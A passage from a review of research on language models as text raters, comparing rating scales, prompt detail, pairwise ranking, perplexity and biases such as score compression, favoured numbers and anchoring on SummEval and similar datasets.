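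Rounding can't explain the results on the −3 to 3 scale, which has the same seven points as the 1–7 scale with 4 subtracted from each label. For sentiment, it worked as well as the 1–7 scale, since 0 is a natural label for a neutral sentence. For toxicity, it led models to score 0.31 points too high on average. The least toxic sentences should get −3, but a model may give them 0 to indicate that nothing is wrong, which converts to 4, the middle of the human scale. The largest bias in the study, 0.76 points, came from Claude Sonnet 5 on this scale with the shortest prompt.

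Longer prompts, which describe every point on the scale, largely prevented this mistake. Across all four scales, the average toxicity error fell from 0.68 with the shortest prompt to 0.64 with a medium one and 0.50 with the longest. Agreement with the human ratings, measured by alpha, rose from 0.910 to 0.916 and then 0.941. For sentiment, alpha stayed at about 0.96 with every prompt. Changing the scale moved the toxicity bias by 0.19 points on average, but by only 0.07 when the researchers left out the −3 to 3 scale.

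The choice of scale also affected which model ranked best. Across the 12 combinations of scale and prompt, five models came first at least once for sentiment and six did for toxicity. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the 0-to-100 scale. With alphas this high, though, the gaps between models can be tiny, so a drop of several places may make little practical difference.

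Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging the scores of three different models reduced the bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity when the scale and prompt could also differ. Averaging one model's scores from three different scales reduced the toxicity bias by 25%, but by only 5% when the −3 to 3 scale was excluded. Varying the scale therefore helped mainly by reducing the influence of that scale, which performed badly. Adding a second model brought the largest gain, and adding more than three brought little further improvement.

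### Why the studies favour different scales

Li and colleagues found the best agreement on their shortest scale, 0 to 5, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff found less error on finer scales. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the 0-to-5 scale allowed fractions and so could be as fine as the others. Neither study therefore shows that coarse scores are better. Allowing fractions may not be enough to get finer scores, however, since models in the G-Eval study tended to write whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals.

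The studies also differed in whether people rated the texts again for each scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, like Fujinuma, compared every model score with the same human ratings, so any difference between scales came from the models. In the other study, twelve students rated the texts again on each scale, so differences could also come from how the students used the numbers. That design suits a team that plans to give people and models the same new scale. Comparing every scale with one set of human ratings is more useful for someone who already has 1-to-5 ratings from people.

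In both studies that changed the numbers on the scale but kept the same number of points, the choice of numbers mattered, but for different reasons. Fujinuma's small models favoured particular digits. The newer models had trouble when a number's usual meaning, such as 0 for neutral, conflicted with its place on the scale. It isn't known whether the newer models would also be sensitive to a change from 1–5 to 2–6 when rating summaries. Their steady sentiment ratings suggest they might be less affected, but sentiment is easier to rate.

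When people have already rated summaries from 1 to 5, the evidence supports giving the model the same scale, explaining what each number means, and getting finer scores by averaging its ratings or using the token probabilities. A scale with more points might work as well or better, but no large study of summaries has yet tested one against fixed human ratings.

### Words and yes-or-no answers

*Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) compared two numeric scales, 1–5 and 1–10, with two verbal scales, one with five options from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree" and one with only yes and no. GPT-3.5 Turbo and four open 7-billion-parameter models rated answers for harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, using 1,000 examples for each criterion.

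The models' 1–5 scores agreed better with their 1–10 scores than with their verbal answers. The yes-or-no answers agreed poorly with the 1–10 scores. When the researchers asked for the same rating five times, most models were also less consistent with verbal or yes-or-no answers than with numbers. The exception was Mistral 7B, the most consistent model overall.

Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because a yes doesn't show whether the model would have given an 8 or a 10. The prompt for the verbal scale was also awkward, because it offered degrees of agreement but named only a quality, such as helpfulness, with no statement to agree with. A scale from "poor" to "excellent" might have worked better.

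Lee and colleagues measured consistency, which doesn't show which scale is closest to human judgement. They compared the models with only one outside standard, GPT-4 Turbo, and only on the 1–5 scale. Averaging five answers on that scale usually brought a model's ratings closer to GPT-4 Turbo's. For Llama 2 on harmlessness, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.52. GPT-3.5 Turbo was less consistent than Mistral on most of the qualities but matched GPT-4 Turbo about as well.

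Yes-or-no answers can hide differences between models, too. In a second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their ten models decide whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions were correct. The models could see the right answer, and their decisions were correct 96.5% of the time on average. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because for 553 of the questions a decision counted as correct if it matched the one made by at least 90% of the model and prompt combinations. On the other 47, which the researchers decided by hand, accuracy was 64.4%.

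Models with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors, compared with 41% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so favouritism is one possible explanation. Longer prompts made the models stricter, and the average share of errors that were wrong answers accepted fell from 81% to 52%, with little change in accuracy. Reducing the models' reasoning effort changed almost nothing.

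### Comparing two texts instead of rating one

A researcher who needs only a ranking can avoid choosing a scale by asking which of two texts is better. People may also find this easier. The annotators of the Yelp rewrites agreed much more on naturalness when they chose between two sentences than when they scored a single sentence.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, first tried to correct models' ordinary ratings. They multiplied a model's probability for each score by how often people gave that score, and divided it by how often the model did. If the model differed from people only in how often it gave each score, this should have removed much of the error. For a set of stories, the mean absolute error fell from 1.62 to 1.16, which is still large. For the coherence of SummEval summaries, it rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The researchers concluded that models and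 people apply different standards, which adjusting the scores can't fix.

They then had models compare texts in pairs and built a ranking with merge sort, a standard sorting method:

1. Split the summaries into small groups and put each group in order.
2. Merge two ordered groups by asking the model to compare the best remaining summary from each, and move the winner to the new list.
3. Repeat until all the summaries are in one list.

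Ranking 16 summaries this way takes at most 49 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 with each pair in both orders. The method relies on consistent choices from the model, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A version called PairS-beam keeps several possible rankings open when the model's choice is uncertain. The table gives Spearman's rho with SummEval's human ratings for both PairS-beam and ordinary ratings.

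| Model | Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Rating | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Comparing | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Rating | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Comparing | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | Rating | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | Comparing | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

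Comparing pairs of summaries worked better than rating them for every aspect except consistency, where it made almost no difference for GPT-4 Turbo and lowered the correlation with human scores for the other two models. Liu, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the many human consistency scores of 5. When two summaries are both faultless, a model using a rating scale can give each a 5, but a model that must choose between them has to decide on some other basis, which adds noise to the ranking.

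With GPT-4 Turbo, plain merge sort scored 0.53 for coherence and 0.58 for relevance, nearly as high as the careful version. The improvement over rating therefore didn't require a very large number of requests.

*Who can we trust?*, by Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), used comparisons by a "jury" of eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair of an article's 16 summaries in both orders. The researchers turned the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each summary a quality *s* and sets

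P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + e^(−(*s*A − *s*B)/σ)]

In the standard version, σ is 1 for every judge. Qian and colleagues estimated a separate σ for each judge from the comparisons alone, without human ratings. If A is one unit better than B, a judge with a σ of 1 prefers A with a probability of 0.73, and a judge with a σ of 2 does so with a probability of 0.62. Judges that often had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, got a high σ and so had less influence on the ranking.

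Averaged over the four aspects, the jury's correlation with human ratings was 0.494 when every judge counted equally and 0.505 with the separate σ values. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504 alone. The jury did about as well as its best member, but the researchers didn't need to know which member that was. The method needs the models' token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

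The main results include no ordinary ratings, but Fujinuma had used two of the judge models to rate the same dataset from 1 to 5. The table shows their correlations side by side.

| Aspect | Llama 3.1 8B, rating | Llama 3.1 8B, comparing | Qwen2.5 7B, rating | Qwen2.5 7B, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.309 | 0.484 | 0.370 | 0.448 |
| Consistency | 0.487 | 0.451 | 0.479 | 0.410 |
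| Relevance | 0.341 | 0.510 | 0.347 | 0.515 |

Coherence and relevance again show large gains, and consistency shows a loss. The sizes of the gains are uncertain because the prompts differed, the jury study averaged correlations within articles and the other study may not have, and 240 comparisons per article take 15 times as many requests as 16 ratings. A fair test would have the model rate each summary 15 times and average the scores.

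Comparisons also produce only an order, so anyone who needs a cutoff still has to choose a scale.

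## Do more detailed instructions improve agreement?

The shortest rating prompt consists of a text and a request for a score from 1 to 5. A researcher can add several things to it:

- a definition of the aspect
- a description of each point on the scale
- evaluation steps, like the ones in G-Eval's prompts
- example texts with the scores that people gave them
- a reference answer, such as a good summary of the same article

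The definition and the score descriptions together form a rubric. The table shows an invented prompt for relevance at three levels of detail.

| Level | Instructions to the model |
|---|---|
| Generic | Rate the quality of this summary from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). |
| Aspect named | Rate the relevance of this summary from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). |
| Full rubric | Rate relevance, meaning how well the summary selects the important content of the article and omits the rest. 5: every important point and nothing unnecessary. 4: a minor omission or a little unnecessary detail. 3: one major omission or a lot of unnecessary detail. 2: several major omissions. 1: almost nothing important. |

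The summary of the football article in SummEval left out Manchester City, the club that wanted the player, and scored 3 for relevance. A model given the generic prompt might also lower the score for the clumsy last sentence, which has nothing to do with relevance. If the prompt names relevance, the model still has to judge how much the missing club matters. The full rubric assigns a 3 to a summary with one major omission.

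### Comparing the levels

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts at these three levels. It tested seven models on eight datasets with human ratings of 34 qualities, from fluency to empathy. The rubrics came from the annotators' guidelines. Each model rating was the average of 20 answers at a temperature of 0.3.

The table gives Pearson's *r* with the human ratings for six of the models. The seventh, Prometheus 2, specialises in evaluation with full rubrics and did very poorly with the two shorter prompts.

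| Model | Generic | Aspect named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the aspect raised the six models' average agreement from 0.30 to 0.34, and the full rubric raised it to 0.36. Most of the rubric's gain came from two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral. GPT-4 Turbo gained almost nothing from the rubric, and Phi-3 did worse with it.

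### Perplexity

Murugadoss and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't ask for a rating at all. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens it is

perplexity = exp[ −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token) ]

where *p*(token) is the probability the model gave to each token after reading everything before it. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

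The researchers used the perplexity of each response, given only its task, as a measure of quality. Well-written text should be easier to predict, so low perplexity should go with high ratings. The correlations in the table are positive, presumably because the researchers reversed the sign.

| Dataset | Texts | Perplexity | Generic | Aspect named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.408 | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
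| InstruSum | News summaries written to instructions | 0.160 | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| OpinSummEval | Summaries of reviews | 0.179 | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.328 |
| Hanna | Stories | 0.237 | 0.232 | 0.262 | 0.318 |
| TheNextChapter | Stories | 0.275 | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |
| TopicalChat | Conversations | 0.189 | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| Roscoe | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.159 | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 |
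| FLASK | Knowledge and problem solving | 0.448 | 0.365 | 0.409 | 0.408 |

Compared with just naming the aspect, the full rubric improved agreement with human ratings on stories and reasoning but made almost no difference on the three sets of summaries. The generic prompt gives the model no basis for rating SummEval's four aspects differently, yet the resulting scores matched the human ratings nearly as well as separate ratings with full rubrics did.

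Perplexity correlated with human ratings better than any of the prompts did on SummEval. The gap was large for fluency, where the correlation was 0.430 for perplexity and between 0.310 and 0.314 for the prompts. Perplexity worked badly when the rater had to compare a text with its source. In TopicalChat, where people judged whether replies were grounded in the facts supplied, Llama 3 70B's perplexity correlated with their judgements at 0.084, and its prompted ratings at about 0.30.

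These averages cover partly different models, because the study has no perplexity figures for GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they don't show that perplexity beats the best prompted model. In the study that ranked summaries by merge sort, GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary fluency ratings had a Spearman's rho of 0.42 with human ratings, about the same as perplexity here.

Perplexity correlated perfectly (1.000) with human ratings of harmlessness in FLASK. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest this may reflect the training that discourages models from writing harmful text. A more likely reason is that very few responses had harmlessness ratings; with only two texts, for example, any correlation is either 1 or −1.

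Perplexity would probably be less useful for summaries by recent models, which are nearly all fluent and easy to predict. It can also favor repetitive text. In "caught on camera camera camera", each repetition makes the next one more predictable, but SummEval's experts gave the summary containing this phrase 1.7 for fluency.

### An early test in nine languages

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, 2023) found little benefit from more detailed instructions. GPT-4 rated summaries, continuations and other documents in nine languages for five qualities, on yes-or-no or 0-to-2 scales. The researchers wrote the detailed instructions by having GPT-4 expand the ones the annotators had received, then editing the result by hand.

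GPT-4's agreement with the annotators fell by about 0.01 with the detailed instructions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It was lower by a similar amount when one prompt asked for all five ratings than when each quality had its own prompt. For summaries, agreement was 0.93 in every version. Adding scored examples made no significant difference. The paper is unclear about whether the detailed version used one prompt per quality or a single prompt for all five, so the drop may not come from the detail.

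Detailed instructions seemed to make GPT-4 slightly less likely to give the top score, which it gave to most texts. This improvement could have lowered its agreement with human annotators, because they also gave most texts the top score. Suppose the annotators give the top score to 90 of 100 texts. A model that gives it to all 100 agrees with them on 90. A stricter model that correctly marks down five of the ten weaker texts but wrongly marks down six good ones agrees on 89, even though it detects some weak texts and the other model detects none.

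### The same rubric in a different layout

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models rate differently when a rubric keeps its meaning but changes the order or labels of its scores. The standard prompt listed the descriptions from score 1 to score 5. Other versions listed them from 5 to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letter grades (E to A) or Roman numerals. The table shows Spearman's rho between the models' ratings and human ratings of 2,780 responses from BigGen-Bench.

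| Model | 1 to 5 | 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.567 | 0.584 | 0.595 | 0.563 | 0.575 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.518 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Mistral Small | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.511 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.483 | 0.484 | 0.481 |

Listing the scores from 5 to 1 raised the correlation with human ratings for all five models here, by 0.016 on average. On FLASK, the other dataset with human ratings, the average gain was only 0.002, and two models got worse. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats such as descending order or letters, but warn against random order, which they say tends to hurt every model. In their own table, however, random order gave GPT-4o its highest correlation. The best format depends on the model, and the differences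 are small enough that a researcher without human ratings has little reason to change the usual 1-to-5 order.

Individual scores changed more than the correlations did. Reversing the order changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores on BigGen-Bench and 46% of Qwen3 8B's. But the researchers didn't run the same prompt twice, and models can give different scores to the same text even at a temperature of 0, so the reversal may not have caused all of these changes.

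Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) included that missing comparison in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then subtracted the answers from 6 to convert them back. On SummEval, GPT-4o-mini gave the same score 90% of the time when the ordinary prompt was repeated, but only 65% of the time when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell only from 86% to 82%. For six of the seven models, the reversal affected coherence or relevance scores most and consistency scores least, perhaps because a model can check consistency against the article. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose consistency scores were affected most.

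Averaging the ordinary and reversed scores raised Kendall's tau with SummEval's human ratings by 0.010 to 0.021 for six of the seven models. Some of that gain may come simply from averaging two scores, which also breaks ties.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that models favour certain positions in a list of score descriptions, and that these positions differ between models. It proposes running the prompt several times, reordering the list so that each score appears equally often in each position. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on rubrics alone, without the texts to evaluate, and could still partly predict the models' scores. A demanding rubric should lead to lower scores, so this doesn't prove bias. Stronger evidence is that models often failed to change their decisions reliably when the researchers reversed the criterion.

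### Criteria and reference answers for a single task

The clearest evidence that more detailed instructions improve agreement comes from Yamauchi and colleagues, who removed parts of the prompt for BigGen-Bench. The table shows how well the model's ratings, averaged over five answers, correlate with human ratings.

| What the prompt included | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
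| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

These gains are much larger than those on SummEval, probably because BigGen-Bench has separate, handwritten criteria for its tasks. Suppose a model is rating a reply to a customer who wants a refund, and the criterion is whether the reply follows the shop's 30-day refund limit. Without the criterion, the model might give a high score to a reply that politely grants a refund after 60 days. It is much easier for a model to guess what makes a news summary relevant without detailed instructions.

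Describing every score may be unnecessary. Yamauchi and colleagues found that model ratings matched human ratings about as well when the instructions described only scores 1 and 5 as when they described all five.

Reference answers also helped in the experiments by Li, Dou and colleagues. GPT-4o's rho with human ratings was 0.567 on BigGen-Bench and 0.553 on FLASK without a reference answer. With a reference answer labelled as a 5, it rose to 0.605 and 0.634, although those figures use the majority of three ratings, which probably accounts for a little of the gain. When the reference answer was labelled with a lower score, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give other answers similar scores, so a reference labelled 2 would pull ratings towards 2.

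The researchers therefore recommend using a reference only if it deserves full marks. SummEval's human-written reference summaries don't qualify, since the experts gave them only middling scores for coherence. Labelling one of them as a 5 would give the model a different standard from the experts'.

### The annotators' guidelines and refined rubrics

A model might match annotators better if it received exactly the instructions they did, or a clearer version. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested both ideas on 320 SummEval summaries with five current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

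To refine the guidelines, the researchers had a model split them into clauses. The five models then applied each clause to a different set of summaries. An editor model rewrote the clauses they disagreed on most, sometimes adding examples that all five models had passed or failed. The procedure used no human ratings. As a control, the researchers applied the same editing to an equal number of other clauses.

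The table shows how well the models agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) and how well their average scores agreed with the experts' (Kendall's tau).

| Instructions | Agreement between models | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' guidelines | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| G-Eval's prompts | 0.541 | 0.506 |
| Guidelines rewritten once by a model | 0.570 | 0.501 |
| Guidelines split into clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 |
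| Split, with disputed clauses clarified | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Split, with other clauses clarified | 0.572 | 0.516 |

The annotators' guidelines worked no better than G-Eval's prompts. Clarifying the disputed clauses made the models agree more with each other, but not detectably more with the experts. The 95% confidence interval for the change in tau runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or loss remains possible.

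An editor that never sees human ratings may interpret an unclear clause differently from the annotators. Suppose the guidelines tell raters to penalise redundancy, and the models disagree about whether one repeated name counts. The editor could rewrite the clause to deduct a point for any repetition. All five models would then apply the same rule, but the annotators may have ignored repeated names. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between models to find unclear clauses, then using a few human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

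An alternative is to drop unclear criteria. Han and Kim cite CalibratedRubric, a method that removes criteria models apply inconsistently and that raised agreement with human labels on another benchmark.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, did use human ratings, as scored examples. In one experiment, models rated student essays for ideas, organisation, word choice, sentence fluency and conventions. The edited prompts added background information and three human-scored essays, one good, one average and one poor. The average tau with human ratings over the five qualities rose from 0.45 to 0.54 for GPT-4o but fell from 0.54 to 0.52 for Llama 3.1 70B. When GPT-4o gave a single overall score instead, cutting the number of examples from at least ten to three lowered its tau from 0.437 to 0.387.

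Automatic refinement has brought only modest gains elsewhere. *Rubricon* (2026) generates a rubric and revises it in two rounds. On four benchmarks, its alignment with human-written rubrics averaged a rho of 0.428, 9% better than the next-best method. Its advantage in predicting which answers people preferred was half a percentage point.

### Why do summaries gain so little?

Murugadoss and colleagues think that advanced models already judge text quality and relevance largely as people do, so defining these criteria adds little. This fits GPT-4 Turbo's results and would explain why rubrics helped more with stories, which people rated on qualities including empathy and surprise, which are less standard than fluency. It also fits the earlier finding that 11 differently worded prompts for style transfer gave nearly the same ratings.

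Another possibility is that the annotators didn't follow the written rubric. If they scored by general impression, a model that follows the rubric more closely won't get closer to their scores. SummEval's crowd workers seem to have rated this way. Its experts separated the aspects, but they may still have interpreted the rubric's clauses differently, especially for relevance, where they agreed with each other least. Han and Kim's results would fit this explanation, because clearer wording would make the models more uniform without making them more like the experts.

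Neither explanation fits fluency well. The experts agreed on it fairly well, and perplexity correlated with their ratings at 0.430, so the ratings aren't too noisy to match. But prompted models reached only about 0.31, so a rubric had room to improve their ratings. The models may have trouble turning what they can detect into a number, and the reversed-scale experiment suggests that this step is unreliable in some models. The low temperature in Murugadoss and colleagues' study may also have hidden small differences between summaries.

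A direct test would be to give two groups of annotators different rubrics for the same summaries. If people follow their rubrics, a model given the first group's rubric should agree better with the first group than with the second. If changing the model's rubric doesn't change which group it agrees with more, either the people or the model must be ignoring the rubric, and comparing the two groups' ratings would help show which.

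So far, detailed instructions seem most useful when a model can't infer the standard without them, as with criteria written for a single task, unusual qualities of stories, and toxicity. In the October 2026 comparison of scales, longer prompts helped with toxicity but made no difference for sentiment. A short definition is probably enough for the coherence, fluency and relevance of news summaries. Scored examples may help more than a longer definition, since four were enough for two models to pass the alt-test on SummEval.

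None of these experiments varied how detailed the instructions were for style transfer, but content preservation is a good candidate for a more detailed rubric because its name doesn't make clear whether opinions count as content.

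## What systematic errors do model ratings show?

A model's rating can miss the human score by chance, or it can miss in the same direction every time. If a model's ratings of a text have a fixed error *b* and a random error with standard deviation σ, the typical (root mean square) error of the average of *k* ratings is

√(*b*² + σ²/*k*)

Averaging a model's repeated ratings does little to correct a systematic error. For example, if the ratings have a fixed error of 1 point and a random error of 0.5, a single rating is typically off by 1.12 points and the average of ten by 1.01.

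### Scores that are too low

Calderon and colleagues, who devised the alt-test, also counted how often people and models gave each score in SummEval. The table shows the percentages for fluency and the average scores calculated from them.

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0% | 2% | 8% | 2% | 88% | 4.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 18% | 54% | 27% | 1% | 3.11 |
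| Gemini 1.5 Flash, four examples | 0% | 1% | 7% | 24% | 68% | 4.59 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 9% | 42% | 45% | 3% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 0% | 1% | 11% | 30% | 58% | 4.45 |
| Mistral v3 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 59% | 37% | 4.33 |

Without examples, Gemini 1.5 Flash almost never gave a 5, the score that the experts gave 88% of the time. Four examples with the experts' scores brought its average to within 0.2 points of theirs. Its averages for the other aspects had also been too low, and the examples narrowed the gaps from 0.88 to 0.33 points for coherence, from 0.59 to 0.01 for consistency and from 1.13 to 0.54 for relevance.

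A model can match the human distribution of ratings and still rate individual texts wrongly. Suppose experts give nine summaries a 5 and one a 2, and a model gives the same number of each rating but assigns the 2 to a different summary. The distributions are identical, but the model gave the only bad summary a 5, and its ratings have a correlation of −0.11 with the experts' ratings.

Mistral gave a 5 for consistency 97% of the time, not far from the experts' 89%, but its consistency scores correlated with theirs at only 0.10. It also gave a 5 for relevance 95% of the time, while the experts did so 22% of the time. Mistral probably gave high scores on every aspect, and most summaries happened to deserve a 5 for consistency.

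Exact agreement can also rise just because the distribution of the model's scores changes. If Gemini 1.5 Flash had assigned its fluency scores at random in the proportions above, it would have matched the experts on 6% of summaries without examples and 61% with them.

The examples may also have improved the model's judgement. In samples of 100 SummEval ratings, its correlation with the experts rose from 0.47 to 0.60, and the correlation also rose for the three other models that Calderon and colleagues tested with examples. But these samples appear to mix the four aspects, so part of the gain may reflect only differences in the aspects' average scores. On another 1-to-5 task, rating the quality of prompts for chatbots, examples raised the correlation for two models and lowered it for the other two.

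The researchers chose the examples at random. If all four came from the fluency ratings, there was a 60% chance that all were scored 5. A prompt with only 5s teaches a model to give high scores without showing it what should lower them. Including one example of each score would avoid this, although the model might then give all five scores equally often.

Another remedy is to calibrate the scores, for example by adding the average difference between human and model scores on a sample of human-rated texts. Each aspect needs its own correction, since Gemini 1.5 Flash would need an extra 1.65 points for fluency but only 0.59 for consistency. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking, so it can't separate the 54% of summaries that all got a 3. More elaborate calibration can make scores worse, as it did when Liu, Zhou and colleagues adjusted models' coherence scores for SummEval.

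Combining models doesn't help if they share the error. Without examples, the four Google and OpenAI models gave average fluency scores between 2.9 and 3.4. When Calderon and colleagues took the most common score across several models and prompts, the average winning rate on SummEval was only 0.02, far below that of GPT-4o-mini alone with four examples.

### Predictable text

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) is a broader study of biases. It used more than 560,000 model outputs, mostly ratings of SummEval by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current models.

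Stureborg and colleagues first tested whether GPT-4 favoured predictable text, meaning text with low perplexity. They grouped the summaries by score and calculated the average perplexity of each group, then did the same for the articles. The results for coherence were:

| Coherence score | Summaries, by GPT-4's score | Summaries, by experts' score | Articles, by GPT-4's score | Articles, by experts' score |
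|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Summaries that experts scored highly were slightly more predictable than the rest, but the difference was more than six times as large for summaries scored highly by GPT-4. Some of this gap could arise because GPT-4 and the experts gave each score to different numbers of summaries. For fluency, perplexity fell by about the same amount from score 2 to score 5 for GPT-4 (1.44) as for the experts (1.32).

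GPT-4 gave higher scores to summaries of more predictable articles, while the experts' scores had no clear relation to how predictable an article was. Stureborg and colleagues call this familiarity bias. They did not rewrite summaries to change only their predictability, so they haven't shown that predictability caused the higher scores. None of their recommended settings is meant to correct the bias.

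GPT-3.5 also relied on the summary's wording more than it should have. When the researchers removed the article from the prompt, its agreement with the experts (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.330 to 0.183 for relevance and from 0.250 to 0.167 for consistency. A rater needs the article to judge either aspect properly, so the remaining agreement must come from features of the summary that correlate with relevance and consistency. A model that uses such features could give a high score to a well-written summary of the wrong article.

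### Favoured numbers and finer scales

When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated summaries from 1 to 100, nearly all of their 64,000 scores were above 60, and most were above 70. Both models gave 90 and 95 far more often than neighbouring numbers such as 92. The scale therefore had far fewer than 100 usable points.

Stureborg and colleagues compared five scales, using either one answer from GPT-4 at temperature 0 or the average of ten answers at temperature 1. The table shows Kendall's tau between GPT-4's ratings and the experts' ratings, averaged over the four aspects.

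| Scale | One answer | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 5, with "weak" or "strong" added | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| 1 to 5, in thirds of a point | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

This is direct evidence that a longer scale can help with summaries, because the researchers compared every scale with the same expert ratings. But the evidence comes from one 2023 model, and the best scale varied by aspect. The 100-point scale was best for coherence, the 10-point scale for relevance, and thirds of a point for consistency and fluency.

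Averaging ten answers helped on the 1-to-5 scale but lowered tau on the 10-point scale. Ties may explain the drop, as they did when G-Eval's weighted scores lowered tau. Averaging can still help someone who must use a 1-to-5 scale, but it won't stop a model from giving a particular number too often.

### When one score influences the next

Asking for all four aspects in one answer takes one prompt instead of four, but the model's earlier scores are then in its context when it writes the later ones. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979 when it gave them together, compared with 0.315 for the experts' scores.

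The high correlation doesn't prove that the first score caused the second, because both could reflect a single overall judgment by GPT-4. Stureborg and colleagues tested the effect of order more directly by having GPT-3.5 rate coherence first, second, third or fourth. Its tau with the experts was 0.400, 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368, respectively. The modest drop in agreement at later positions is consistent with earlier scores acting as an anchor.

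Using a separate prompt for each aspect removes the influence of earlier scores but takes four times as many requests. It can't prevent a general impression from affecting all four scores, since the model reads the same summary each time.

### The recommended settings

Stureborg and colleagues combined their findings into four recommendations:

- use a scale from 1 to 10
- don't ask for reasoning before the score, and set the temperature to 0
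- include the source text, even for aspects that shouldn't require it
- rate one aspect per prompt

The second recommendation reflects an experiment in which GPT-3.5 did best at low temperatures when it gave only a score. When it also gave its reasoning, it did better at a temperature of about 0.5, probably because the sampled explanations then differed more. The best results with reasoning, averaged over ten answers, were worse than those from a single score given without reasoning.

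The researchers tested the combined settings with GPT-4 Turbo on RoSE, a dataset in which annotators had counted how many individual facts each summary captured. Tau was 0.220 for news articles and 0.308 for chat dialogues. For news, this was significantly better than G-Eval and, at only the 90% level, than Chiang and Lee's method of asking for a rating and then an explanation. For dialogues, only the advantage over G-Eval was significant. Because the researchers tested the settings together, the gain can't be attributed to any single setting, and a tau of 0.220 is still low.

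Later studies have retested some of these findings. Fujinuma also found that models favour certain numbers, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found a benefit from finer scales. Reasoning before scoring has mostly helped newer models little. The figures for predictable text and anchoring come only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Rating the same summary again

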